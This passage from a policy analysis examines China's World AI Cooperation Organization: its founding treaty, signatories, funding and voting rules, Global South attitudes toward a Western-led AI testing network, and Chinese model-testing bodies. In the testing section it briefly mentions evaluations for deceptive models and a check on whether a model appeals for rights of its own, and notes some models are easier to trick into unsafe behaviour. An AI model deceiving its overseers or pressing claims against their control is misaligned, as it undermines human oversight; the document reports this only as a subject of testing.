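Yet none of the 2026 document's fifteen points proposes testing models. The closest is a call for countries to recognise one another's standards, which would make cooperation easier. The 2025 document had a narrower idea, that countries might recognise one another's safety assessments, but the 2026 one leaves it out. This may be an accident of drafting, since a general agreement on standards could also cover tests. Still, the 2025 document contains more about Chinese plans for an international testing system than the 2026 one does.

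The statement is also a weak commitment. Officials and experts from more than 100 countries and international organisations attended the conference, but attending doesn't bind a government to what the chair publishes.

On 17 July the planning agency and other Chinese ministries issued a second action plan, this one on China's own cooperation with other countries. It covers eight areas, of which China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) named five: data, computing power, open source, applications and digital talent. These five are things a country needs to use AI, and they do not include testing. The agency published ten examples of Chinese cooperation abroad with the plan.

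The firmest promises of the week came from Xi's speech. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. It will set up cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and bring its AI weather-warning system, Mazu, to 30 countries. Caixin Global's report on the launch lists these pledges alongside WAICO, but they are China's own commitments and don't depend on the new organisation. They are fairly modest, since 5,000 places over five years is about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world.

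### What the founding agreement sets up

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its official aim is to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance so that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, but the organisation is not part of the UN system. In GAIGI, China had spoken of an international institution that would come out of discussions at the UN, but it founded WAICO by inviting governments to sign a treaty in Shanghai.

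WAICO has two main organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can create subsidiary bodies and working groups. SESEC reports that any state may join and that the Council can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. The United States, the EU or a UN agency could therefore follow the work without joining. On paper, this makes WAICO much more open than the Network.

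Outsiders know much less about how WAICO will work in practice. SESEC's summary of the agreement leaves out how the Council votes, who pays for the Secretariat and how many countries must ratify before the treaty takes effect. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), said in August that little was known about how WAICO works or is funded. Her comment appears in CEIAS's collection of expert views, *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026).

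These details will determine how much power China has. If the Council decides by majority, China could lose a vote in its own organisation. If it needs consensus, which China favoured for AI governance in GAIGI, China could block anything, but so could any other member, such as Lesotho or Dominica. Funding could matter more than votes, because a Secretariat in Shanghai that relied on China for most of its budget would find it hard to work on anything Beijing disliked, such as an unflattering test of a Chinese model.

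The agreement gives WAICO three priorities:

- building members' capacity to use AI, through policy exchanges, training, joint research and technical cooperation
- matching supply with demand, so that countries wanting AI for their industries or public services can find partners and build open-source systems together
- supporting the UN, including its development goals and the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024

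The second priority is unusual for a body that also promotes global governance. Suppliers of cheap language models and data centres are often Chinese, so WAICO could bring Chinese companies a good deal of business. That isn't improper, and poorer countries may welcome the help. But an organisation that helps sell AI systems would have a conflict of interest if it later began certifying their safety.

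China has also set up a World Data Organization in Beijing. SESEC expects it to handle data governance while WAICO handles AI cooperation from Shanghai. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan has offered to host a regional office of WAICO for Central Asia.

### No mandate for testing, a possible one for standards

Neither SESEC's summary nor the foreign ministry's account of the agreement mentions any power for WAICO to test models, accredit testers or recognise test results. SESEC's summary does include a general aim of reducing risks and promoting safe and trustworthy AI.

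WAICO's role in standards is less clear. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), which brings together the communications authorities of post-Soviet countries, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source. The three priorities in SESEC's account include open source but not harmonising standards. The RCC's description carries some weight because six of WAICO's founding signatories belong to the RCC. Blablová also thinks that cooperation on standards is one of WAICO's pillars, though people overstate its importance.

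Most likely, WAICO can discuss and promote standards but not impose them. Harmonising standards could simply mean encouraging members to adopt existing ISO standards, as China recommended in 2025, or it could mean drafting new ones. The Council can set up whatever working groups it chooses, so it could start one on standards or testing without a new treaty.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General and a guest at the Shanghai conference, made the clearest appeal there for common testing rules. According to Caixin Global, he asked for mutually recognised standards for model testing, risk identification and legal liability. No one gave WAICO the job of setting such standards.

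### Who has joined

WAICO's list of signatories has grown quickly. It had 29 on 16 July 2026. Dominica signed on 30 July and seven more countries the next day, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to 37. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) puts the total at 38 by 10 November but doesn't identify the new signatory.

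The table follows SESEC's grouping, which counts Russia as Asian.

| Region | Signed 16 July | Signed 30–31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
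| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |

Kenya is the only country that belongs to both WAICO and the Network. Its double membership shows that a government can join one without leaving the other.

The list of members is mixed. CEIAS described the first 29 as countries of the Global South, but Russia, Belarus and Serbia are not. Several members are authoritarian states with close ties to Beijing or Moscow, while Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia are large democracies.

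By ordinary population figures, the 37 countries hold roughly 40% of the world's population, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that. SESEC repeats a Chinese science exchange centre's estimate that they hold nearly half of the world's population and territory, which overstates their share of the population. SESEC also points out that most members have limited technical abilities. No member except China is home to a developer that competes with the leading American and Chinese companies.

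The 37 did not include South Korea, Singapore, Australia or any member of the EU or the G7. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which belong with China to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, had not signed by the end of July. Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Mexico and Argentina were also missing. Thailand was not on the list either, although its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the Shanghai conference. Any of these countries could be the unnamed 38th member.

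### Signatures and ratifications

Chinese officials call every signatory a founding member, but a signature usually shows only that a government intends to join. The treaty binds a country once that country has ratified or otherwise formally accepted it.

China was the first country to ratify, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) confirmed. Its legislature's standing committee voted to ratify on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), nearly four months after the signing. The one-sentence decision, which Beijing Daily published that day, attaches no conditions. Brazil's minister for public management, Esther Dweck, had represented her country at the July ceremony, but Brazilian treaties normally need the approval of Congress, so a signature alone would not make Brazil a member.

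Russia came next. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed an order accepting the agreement, and the government published the order on 18 November, the Russian news site Vesti reported. Vesti and Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, both reported that the order tells the Russian foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. Evidently China keeps the official record of who has joined, as host countries often do.

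Two formal acceptances out of 38 is a slow start, but not surprising for a treaty less than five months old. WAICO's leadership was still unsettled when SESEC described it, and no public report has since named a secretary-general or given a budget. In November China was still preparing the organisation for full operation and inviting more countries to join. WAICO has a treaty, a host city and many signatories, but no record of work to judge it by yet.

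### Public good or parallel institution?

Chinese leaders present WAICO as a service to countries that others have neglected. Xi called it a major step "to answer the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and Chinese officials describe AI as an international public good that should benefit every country. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) cited the widening gap between countries with advanced digital technology and those without it as the reason. In the notes to a Tsinghua University podcast, CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), Chinese scholars credit WAICO with strengthening developing countries' voice in AI governance.

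This account has some support from outside China. Tokayev praised Chinese leadership and thought WAICO could become a leading institution. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of GAIGI and said that a handful of countries or companies could not be left to govern AI. Xinhua reported this last remark as support for WAICO, but it applies just as well to an arrangement that Beijing dominates. Guterres also attended the signing, but that didn't make WAICO part of the UN.

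Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, is much more critical. In CEIAS's collection, he argues that Beijing uses the phrase "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership. They are based on cyber sovereignty, the idea that each state should control the internet and digital technology within its borders. In practice, Caster says, this means deferring to "state control of information" and treating authoritarian technology as a respectable alternative to systems that protect rights.

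Caster doesn't expect WAICO to replace existing bodies, but thinks it can gain influence without doing so, by bringing governments together, training their officials and coordinating research. After some years, such an institution's habits start to look like normal international practice, and its members promote them in more important forums. Caster was particularly troubled by Serbia, a European state that has given WAICO early legitimacy.

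The Chinese documents support part of this criticism. The words "human rights" don't appear in GAIGI, the 2025 action plan or the fifteen points of the 2026 chair's statement, but all three mention sovereignty or respect for different social systems. GAIGI does list democracy and freedom among humanity's common values, and it calls for privacy and protection from discrimination. But it leaves each state to decide what its laws require, and it gives citizens little to appeal to if their government censors AI.

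Caster also notes that, at the UN, China prefers negotiations among governments to forums that include companies, engineers and campaigners. WAICO fits that pattern, since its members are states and its observers will be states or intergovernmental organisations. The Network does too, though it publishes guidance that outsiders can criticise.

The critics can't yet show that WAICO has done any of this. Published summaries of the agreement contain no duty to censor and no common rule about political content. If WAICO's courses taught foreign officials to run China's tests for political content, Caster's warning would look well founded. Caster concedes that China's leadership in AI governance is so far "more aspirational than impactful".

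Blablová, also sceptical, suspects that WAICO mostly groups together projects China was already running with individual countries, and that the vague announcement fits a familiar Chinese pattern. She thinks it may give Beijing more partners, a standing group of supporters at the UN and new markets for its AI. Chinese norms would then spread through cheap models and the infrastructure that runs them, with little need for formal documents. But she also thinks users in many countries would benefit if WAICO encouraged stricter testing, since studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

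That route depends on Chinese companies continuing to give away good models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, argues in the same collection that Beijing wants open-weight systems to become the world's default, especially where cost matters more than top performance. But developers can't charge much for something that anyone can download, and fierce competition at home keeps their profits low. A WAICO member that builds its public services on these models would be relying on companies that may struggle to pay for the next generation of models.

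## Do Global South governments see the network as a Western bloc?

At least 37 governments have signed WAICO's founding agreement, but this is weak evidence of what they think of the Network. A government might have signed because it dislikes a testing group without China, because it feels shut out of AI governance generally, or just because it wants the training courses.

Critics of the Network often conflate three complaints: that AI governance excludes developing countries, that it excludes China, and that the Network itself is partisan. Each complaint needs its own evidence. Governments in the Global South have often complained about their own exclusion, but they have said little on China's behalf and almost nothing in public about the Network.

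### Developing countries on the outside

The best-known measure of exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an advisory body appointed by the UN Secretary-General. The body compared the membership of seven non-UN AI initiatives, including the OECD's AI principles, a G7 ministerial statement and the Bletchley Declaration. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none.

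China, Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya were not among the 118 countries with no part in any of the initiatives, because all five had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The 118 were mostly smaller and poorer, and giving China a seat in the Network would not help them. The experts also finished their count before the Network first met, so it is not a finding about the Network itself.

Representation has improved since then. The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the first in its series held in a developing country, and 92 countries had signed its declaration by March, according to a policy brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries whose members include China. Only 75 of the UN's 193 members had belonged to any of the seven earlier initiatives. If all 92 signatories are UN members, at least 17 of the 118 countries that had belonged to none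 have signed the declaration. Every UN member can also take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose terms the General Assembly settled in August 2025.

Signing a declaration doesn't give a country much influence, though. Research ICT Africa judged the commitments made in New Delhi minimal and "operationally thin". The South Centre's brief still argues that having so many overlapping forums pushes many developing countries' priorities aside. Alanoca and Okolo (*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, 2026) agree that the summit moved towards a less Western-centred agenda, but they think companies dominated it. The heads of large technology firms spoke on the fourth day, while civil-society groups had no place in the main discussions. The dates also clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

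### What these governments ask for

Brazil has complained at length about representation. Norberto Moretti, its deputy ambassador to the UN, asked for "a defining role for developing countries" in governing AI at the launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025, in a speech published by Brazil's foreign ministry. He called the Dialogue "an essential platform of much-needed legitimacy and cooperation", which implies that existing forums did not have enough legitimacy. A year earlier, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had told the General Assembly that a few companies in even fewer countries were gaining control of AI, and that every state should take part in governing it.

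India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, put more weight on resources. At the Paris summit in February 2025, which he co-chaired, Modi argued that governance was also about access for everyone, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. At the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro that July, he asked for global standards to verify whether digital content is authentic, according to an opinion piece in The Week. He was asking for common technical rules on deepfakes, not on whether a model can help build a weapon.

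Africa's official texts have a similar emphasis. The African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy calls for an Africa-centred approach focused on development. South Africa used its 2025 G20 presidency to promote an "AI for Africa" initiative on computing power, skills and data. The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* quotes Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, on Kenya moving from "merely a user to a creator of technology".

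Indonesia's national AI roadmap is more pragmatic. According to *AI Governance at a Cross-Roads in ASEAN and BRICS* (Bernhardt, Savelli et al., 2026), its drafters compared the approaches of the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, China, Japan, India, Singapore and Malaysia. That range suggests the government does not think in terms of blocs.

These governments want money, skills, computing power and a say in decisions. Moretti, Lula and Modi didn't mention the Network in any of these speeches. They complain that they themselves are left out, and joining the Network would address only a small part of that complaint.

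### Few complaints on China's behalf

The complaint that AI governance leaves China out comes mainly from China, and Chinese officials usually combine it with the complaint that developing countries are neglected. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published by India's World, recounts that Beijing criticised the summits held since 2023 for neglecting developing countries' priorities. The criticism may be fair, but China had its own reasons for making it, so it can't count as evidence of what Kenya or Brazil thinks.

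Other governments have given China some indirect support. Moretti first endorsed the joint statement of the "G77 and China", the developing countries' negotiating group at the UN, which has worked with China for decades. Moretti also noted that the BRICS leaders wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, and AI rules that avoid "dissension or new forms of structural dependency". China has a seat at the UN, but so do countries such as Dominica and Lesotho, and Brazil was asking on behalf of developing countries.

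The reasons governments gave for joining WAICO are no clearer on this point. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that joining reflected the country's growing commitment to AI and would strengthen its partnerships in the digital sector (Addamah, 2026, *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*). This explanation is about development and contains no protest about anyone's exclusion.

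In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) wrote in May that developing countries had not explicitly endorsed China's diplomatic push on AI or the institutions it was proposing. Two months later, many of them signed the WAICO agreement, so the remark about institutions is out of date. Basu also observed that developing countries are wary of ideological quarrels and will work with China, the EU and the United States if it helps their own digital development, and that observation has held up better.

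Including China doesn't necessarily satisfy Global South governments either. Research ICT Africa calls the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration "Global-North dominated" in the same sentence that names China as one of them. To observers in Cape Town, a declaration signed by the United States, China and several European countries can still look like one that powerful countries wrote for themselves.

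### What people say about the Network itself

Research ICT Africa also comes closest to criticising the testing network directly. It describes the signatories of the Seoul statement of intent as "largely Global North actors", which is fair, since no African country signed. But Research ICT Africa is a research institute, not a government, and its remark concerns the period before Kenya joined the network. The remark also criticises only who took part, and an unrepresentative group may still test models fairly.

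The institute also criticizes what gets tested, arguing that global safety discussions often concentrate on frontier risks and ignore "the immediate harms prevalent in our regions", such as targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. An official who agreed might see the Network as irrelevant to their country's problems but not hostile.

The New Delhi summit offers some evidence that governments share this concern. India persuaded leading AI developers there to make two voluntary commitments, one of which was to strengthen "multilingual and contextual evaluations", which check whether a system works in different languages and cultures. This suggests that testing mattered at the summit, but India's request was to change the tests rather than who runs them.

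Kenya is the only Global South government that has spoken about the Network as a member, and it was enthusiastic. When the Network first met in 2024, Thigo expected it to help "avoid fragmented governance that could hold back innovation", according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Members tend to praise the groups that admit them, so Kenya's enthusiasm is weak evidence of how Brazil or Nigeria sees the Network.

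Other developing countries' later treatment of Kenya is more informative. In 2025, after months in the Network, Kenya coordinated the G77 and China in the UN negotiations on AI, and Moretti thanked it for helping to ensure that the Global South "had their voices heard". If developing countries had seen the Network as a Western bloc, they would have had an obvious reason to want another country to speak for them.

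The American government has given outsiders some grounds for suspicion. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told the New Delhi summit, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", meaning everything from chips to software. Basu notes that the diplomatic part of Washington's AI action plan is limited to countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Officials in Brasília could reasonably wonder what the testing is for, given these statements and the American institute's promise to advocate for US interests in the Network.

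Global South governments have good reason to be suspicious of the Network, but nobody has directly documented that they see it as a Western bloc. The claim is an inference from their wider complaints. Many officials may be silent because they have no opinion, since the Network published its first formal guidance only in July 2026 and no outside government has yet had to act on it. Others may have an opinion but keep it to themselves, because a government that hopes to buy American chips gains little from publicly criticising an American-backed group.

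### Kenya joins everything

If governments say little, their choices may reveal more. Kenya is the best example because it is the only member of both organisations. India's World and SESEC both name Kenya as a WAICO founder, but neither explains why it signed.

Ten weeks after the Shanghai ceremony, Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic, the American AI company, in New York. It covers subjects including skills, research, the use of AI in public services, education and health, and "AI safety and evaluation", according to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). Kenyan law will govern any use of government data. The declaration also recognises that African countries need to be better able to evaluate advanced AI themselves.

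Thigo, who had represented Kenya when the Network was founded, witnessed the signing. Elizabeth Kelly, who signed for Anthropic, had been the founding director of the American safety institute. These links are probably innocent and may well be useful to Kenya, but a sceptic could cite them as a sign that the Network is close to American companies.

Kenya still joined WAICO. A commentary for the Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Kenya’s Stakes in the Global South* describes Kenya as treating India and China as strategic partners rather than contenders, and using both to advance its development. It isn't a government text, but it fits what Kenya has done on AI. Within two years, Kenya joined both the Network and a Chinese-led organisation and entered a partnership with an American developer, and none of them seems to have objected.

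### Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa sign in Shanghai

Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa all signed the WAICO agreement (Digital Policy Alert, *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization was signed*), and none of them is in the Network. This does not establish that they chose WAICO over the Network, because no public document shows that the Network ever offered any of them membership.

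Brazil's dealings with Chinese companies suggest a motive. Three months before the signing, its science ministry and its federal data-processing service agreed to develop AI for government with iFlytek, a Chinese company, according to *Brazil and China Strengthen AI Co-operation to Support State Capacity* (2026) by Forum Macao, which promotes trade between China and Portuguese-speaking countries. One aim was to transfer knowledge to Brazil. A month after the signing, Lula announced a partnership with Huawei and iFlytek to expand Brazil's supercomputing capacity and build models in Portuguese, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026).

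The idea that Brazil joined WAICO for the computers is a guess based on the timing. Brazil got the April agreement without WAICO, and its national AI plan officially aims to strengthen sovereignty and reduce dependence on foreigners, which would be just as hard to reconcile with relying on Huawei as with relying on Microsoft.

Although Indonesia signed in Shanghai, it is also applying to join the OECD. Microsoft promised in 2024 to invest $1.7 billion in data centres, cloud services and training there. Indonesia's planned AI rules borrow from the OECD's principles and the EU's AI Act, which suggests that it does not consider Western-led rules illegitimate.

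### India and Singapore stay out of WAICO

An official of joint-secretary rank, well below a minister, led India's delegation to the Shanghai conference. India did not join WAICO and is the only founding member of BRICS outside the organisation. India's World attributes this to concern about Chinese influence in critical technologies and to the state of relations between the two countries. The opinion piece in The Week gives "security concerns" as a possible reason. Both explanations are plausible, since Indian and Chinese troops have clashed on their disputed border within the past decade. However, neither source quotes an Indian official giving a reason.

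India is also outside the Network, although it has an AI safety institute. Its government hasn't publicly said how it sees the Network, as a Western bloc or otherwise. India's long habit of avoiding other countries' alliances could explain its choices at least as well as any judgement about testing could.

Singapore belongs to the Network but not to WAICO. No official explanation is on record, and the most likely reasons are again guesses. One person Bernhardt and colleagues interviewed about Singapore thought its AI policy was mainly about "maintaining attractiveness and trust for major foreign players". An Indonesian interviewee considered Singapore politically closer to the West than to China. Yet Singapore has worked with a Chinese laboratory on testing, so staying out of WAICO doesn't mean avoiding Chinese testers. Singapore is also one of the world's richest countries and has little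 need for 1,000 places a year on Chinese training courses.

### Twenty interviews

Very few researchers have asked officials and experts in these countries what they think. Bernhardt and colleagues did so in a master's project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, completed in May 2026. They read national AI policies from Brazil, India, Indonesia and Singapore, and sent about 200 invitations to experts in the four countries. Twenty accepted, five for each country, from government, business and civil society.

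The interviews were semi-structured, so the researchers could depart from their prepared questions. The interviews covered national priorities, capacity to govern AI, motives behind policy, dependence on foreign technology, regional cooperation, and whether the country was pursuing a "third way" between the great powers. The researchers then sorted the answers by theme and compared the countries.

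The study found no third way among the four countries, which all borrowed from American, European and Chinese models and adapted what they took. One interviewee said that "Brazil falls very much in between" the United States and the EU. Indonesian interviewees described cooperation through ASEAN as largely symbolic, and a Brazilian interviewee saw little regional influence on national policy. If BRICS has so little effect on how Brazil governs AI, the fact that four of its founders signed the WAICO agreement may not mean that they share a view of testing.

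The interviewees worried more about depending on the West or China than about blocs. An Indonesian campaigner feared that both American and Chinese companies would capture the country's regulators. An Indian expert wanted to rely less on both Western and Chinese hardware. Singaporeans pointed to their reliance on foreign cloud services and chips.

This is student research with a small sample, and it needs careful handling. Nine in ten invitees did not take part, and five interviews can't represent a country. The report also gives what seems to be a single Indian remark in two versions, under different interviewee codes. One version says a country has no sovereignty without "the right to have GPUs and chips" (the processors that run AI), which is about permission. The other says it needs "the right GPUs or chips", which is about equipment.

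More importantly, the researchers didn't set out to study model testing, and the Network is not among their six themes, so the study can't show that officials accept the Network. It does show that when people in four important countries are asked broadly about AI and foreign power, they talk mostly about chips, cloud services, skills and scattered responsibilities at home.

### A poll about regulators

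Opinion polls are larger but even less relevant. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Across the countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025).

Only nine of the 25 countries surveyed were developing or middle-income: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. The medians mostly reflect opinion in richer countries, so they are a poor guide to the Global South. Indians and Indonesians clearly favoured their own countries as regulators of AI. The shares who trusted their own country in that role, 89% in India and 74% in Indonesia, were the highest in the survey.

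The gap between the EU and the United States suggests that respondents didn't see the two, both members of the Network, as one bloc, so "Western" may be the wrong category. But Pew asked the public about regulating AI, which is different from measuring what a model can do, and ministers may not share the public's views. Pew didn't ask about the Network, and few of the people it polled would have heard of it.

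### Do they care who tests?

A simpler rival explanation for much of this evidence is that governments in the Global South are hedging. On this view, they take chips, training and investment from whoever offers them, and don't much mind who tests the models.

Global South countries need computing capacity and affordable AI. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, says Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American total. Money is tight or slow to arrive even in larger economies. India set aside 20 billion rupees for AI in the year to March 2026 but spent 3.79 billion. Chinese models are cheap, so some Indian start-ups begin work on a leading American model and then switch to a Chinese one. In the last week of June 2026, use of Chinese models exceeded that of American models by 78% on OpenRouter, a marketplace that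 gives developers access to many companies' models.

Relying on a single supplier is also risky. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Sameer Patil, of the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, warned that access to any foreign technology, American or Chinese, "can be shut down overnight". A government that takes this risk seriously has good reason to sign with both sides.

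Hedging explains Kenya's and Indonesia's choices well, and Brazil's fairly well. It explains India's less well, since Indian companies use Chinese models but the government declines to join China's organisation. If India cared only about chips and training, it would have had little to lose by signing. Some governments evidently care about their own rivalry with China, even if they care less about the one between China and the West.

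Hedging also doesn't show that these governments regard the Network as neutral. A country hedges because it sees rival powers and doesn't want to depend on either. Kenyan officials may privately think of the Network as mostly Western and WAICO as mostly Chinese, and have joined both for that reason. The claim about bloc politics is that outsiders see a bloc and object to it. Joining both is evidence that Kenya doesn't object, but it doesn't show whether Kenya sees a bloc.

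These governments do seem to care about testing, and the rival reading is weakest in assuming they don't. Brazil's proposed AI law would require algorithmic impact assessments and continued monitoring. Indonesia's roadmap includes safety and robustness among its priorities, although the country still lacks enforceable standards for auditing algorithms. India's national guidelines include its safety institute. Kenya asked for evaluation in its agreement with Anthropic when it could have settled for training courses and software.

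These governments seem to want the ability to test models themselves, in their own languages and for their own purposes. Cai and Guan similarly argue that listing developing countries as signatories is easy, and that real inclusion means enabling them to "genuinely evaluate models" and to control what their governments buy. Their paper comes from a Chinese university, so it can't stand in for the views of African or Latin American officials. But its standard is awkward for WAICO as well as for the Network, since a seat on the Council in Shanghai doesn't give a government the ability to test models.

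Brazil's federal data-processing service is developing AI for government work with iFlytek, and Brazil will soon have to decide whether the results are safe to use. The service can read the Network's published guidance, though Brazil had no part in writing it. WAICO, which Brazil has signed up to join, has no known testing mandate.

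## Could the Chinese-led organisation become a credible rival in testing?

WAICO would need at least six things before a ministry could use its tests in place of the Network's: skilled evaluators, access to models, published methods, money, independence from the developers it tests, and governments that act on the results. So far it has little more than a legal right to raise money. But several Chinese institutions already test models, and WAICO could borrow their people and methods.

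### Chinese testers and their methods

The most obvious partner is the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a government-backed research institute in the same city as WAICO's headquarters. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and the two also tested a range of Chinese and foreign models against it. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, call this a significant step for China, where testers had previously paid little attention to dangers such as deceptive models or AI help with weapons of mass destruction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the risks tested and the methods used had moved closer to those in British and American tests. The laboratory used Inspect, testing software that the British institute wrote and released for free.

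The laboratory had already built its own testing tools. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the laboratory's OpenCompass platform for running tests as widely used. The laboratory also built SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions on toxic content, manipulation, and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

CAICT, the think tank inside China's industry ministry, has a platform called Fangsheng that checks a model's output for gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality". One part of it apparently checks whether a model appeals for rights of its own, which is relevant to the fear that people could lose control of AI.

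So China has evaluators and published methods, but in October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues thought this work was far less mature than American or British testing. That was more than a year ago, and the gap may have narrowed. The laboratory and CAICT both belong to the coalition CnAISDA, which doesn't seem set up to test models itself, so WAICO would probably have to deal with one of them directly.

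Access depends on the model. WAICO's testers could download any open-weight model, including many of the best Chinese ones. After a closed American model was released, they could query it through its paid service, but the company or its government could cut them off, as Washington briefly did to foreign users of two Anthropic models in June. Before release, they would need the developer's permission, and OpenAI and Anthropic seem very unlikely to give an unreleased model to testers in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) observed that major American technology firms didn't even attend the July conference there.

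### Money and independence

China could easily pay for a testing institute. It contributed $29.8 billion of the $100 billion in initial capital for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development bank based in Beijing, according to the U.S.-China Nexus Podcast's *The State of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2024). The British AI institute's original budget of £50 million a year is well under 1% of that contribution.

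WAICO's founding agreement sets out how the organisation may be funded, according to an article-by-article review by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. Members will pay annual dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into ten classes plus an extra one for the least developed. WAICO may also earn revenue from projects. It may accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the contributions do not distort the organisation's purposes.

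If companies such as Alibaba or Huawei helped to fund WAICO, governments would have reason to doubt what it reported about those companies' models. WAICO's task of matching buyers with suppliers already creates a similar problem.

China has no veto on the Council, so the organisation could formally act against Beijing's wishes. Members have to seek consensus, but if they can't reach it, two-thirds of those voting can decide. If all 38 signatories joined and a bare quorum of 26 attended, 18 votes could carry a decision over China's objection. It is less clear whether countries such as Laos or Lesotho would vote to publish an embarrassing test of a Chinese model.

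WAICO could be much less independent than that in its early days. The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications, and China and Russia have already accepted it. With three members, China and Russia would make a quorum and could outvote the third.

The Chinese testers have conflicts of interest too. According to IAPS, the Shanghai laboratory mainly exists to support China's AI industry and contribute technical breakthroughs. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry and plays a leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a group of Chinese companies. The American institute is open to the same complaint because it is part of the Commerce Department, but a government that distrusts the Network for this reason would not solve the problem by switching to the Chinese testers.

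### Who acts on Chinese test results?

CAICT probably has considerable influence over Chinese companies through the industry alliance. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the alliance's safety commitments, which closely resembled those from the Seoul summit. Elmgren and colleagues reported that DeepSeek was missing from a second, slightly broader round in July 2025. A commenter on their article disputed this, saying that the second round was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it carried out the first set.

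No public record shows a foreign government approving or withdrawing a model because of a Chinese test. Persuading foreign governments to act on its tests is the hardest of the six requirements for WAICO to meet, because they would have to choose to rely on it. The Network has barely tried to persuade outsiders yet, but several of its members regulate large markets and can use its methods at home without anyone else's agreement.

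### When the threat to go elsewhere works

A rival can change an older institution without defeating it. In *Contested multilateralism*, Morse and Keohane (2014) describe two ways dissatisfied states can use one international body to challenge another. They can take an issue to an existing body, as African governments did when they took tax talks to the UN. Or they can create a new one, which Morse and Keohane call competitive regime creation. Donor governments and foundations did this in global health, ending the World Health Organization's monopoly by setting up bodies such as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

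The process starts when a group of states wants a change and can't get it from inside the existing institution. If the group has no alternative, the institution carries on as before. If the group has one, the institution would normally give way, because it would risk losing authority if the group went elsewhere. But the institution may not believe the threat, because states have an incentive to exaggerate their alternatives, or a powerful member may block the concession. In either case, the group may then carry out its threat.

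The UN Security Council misjudged a threat of this kind to its terrorist sanctions list, which gave the people on it little chance to defend themselves. The Council made only minor changes until 2008, when the EU's highest court struck down the European rules that enforced the list. The following year the Council created an ombudsperson to receive requests for removal.

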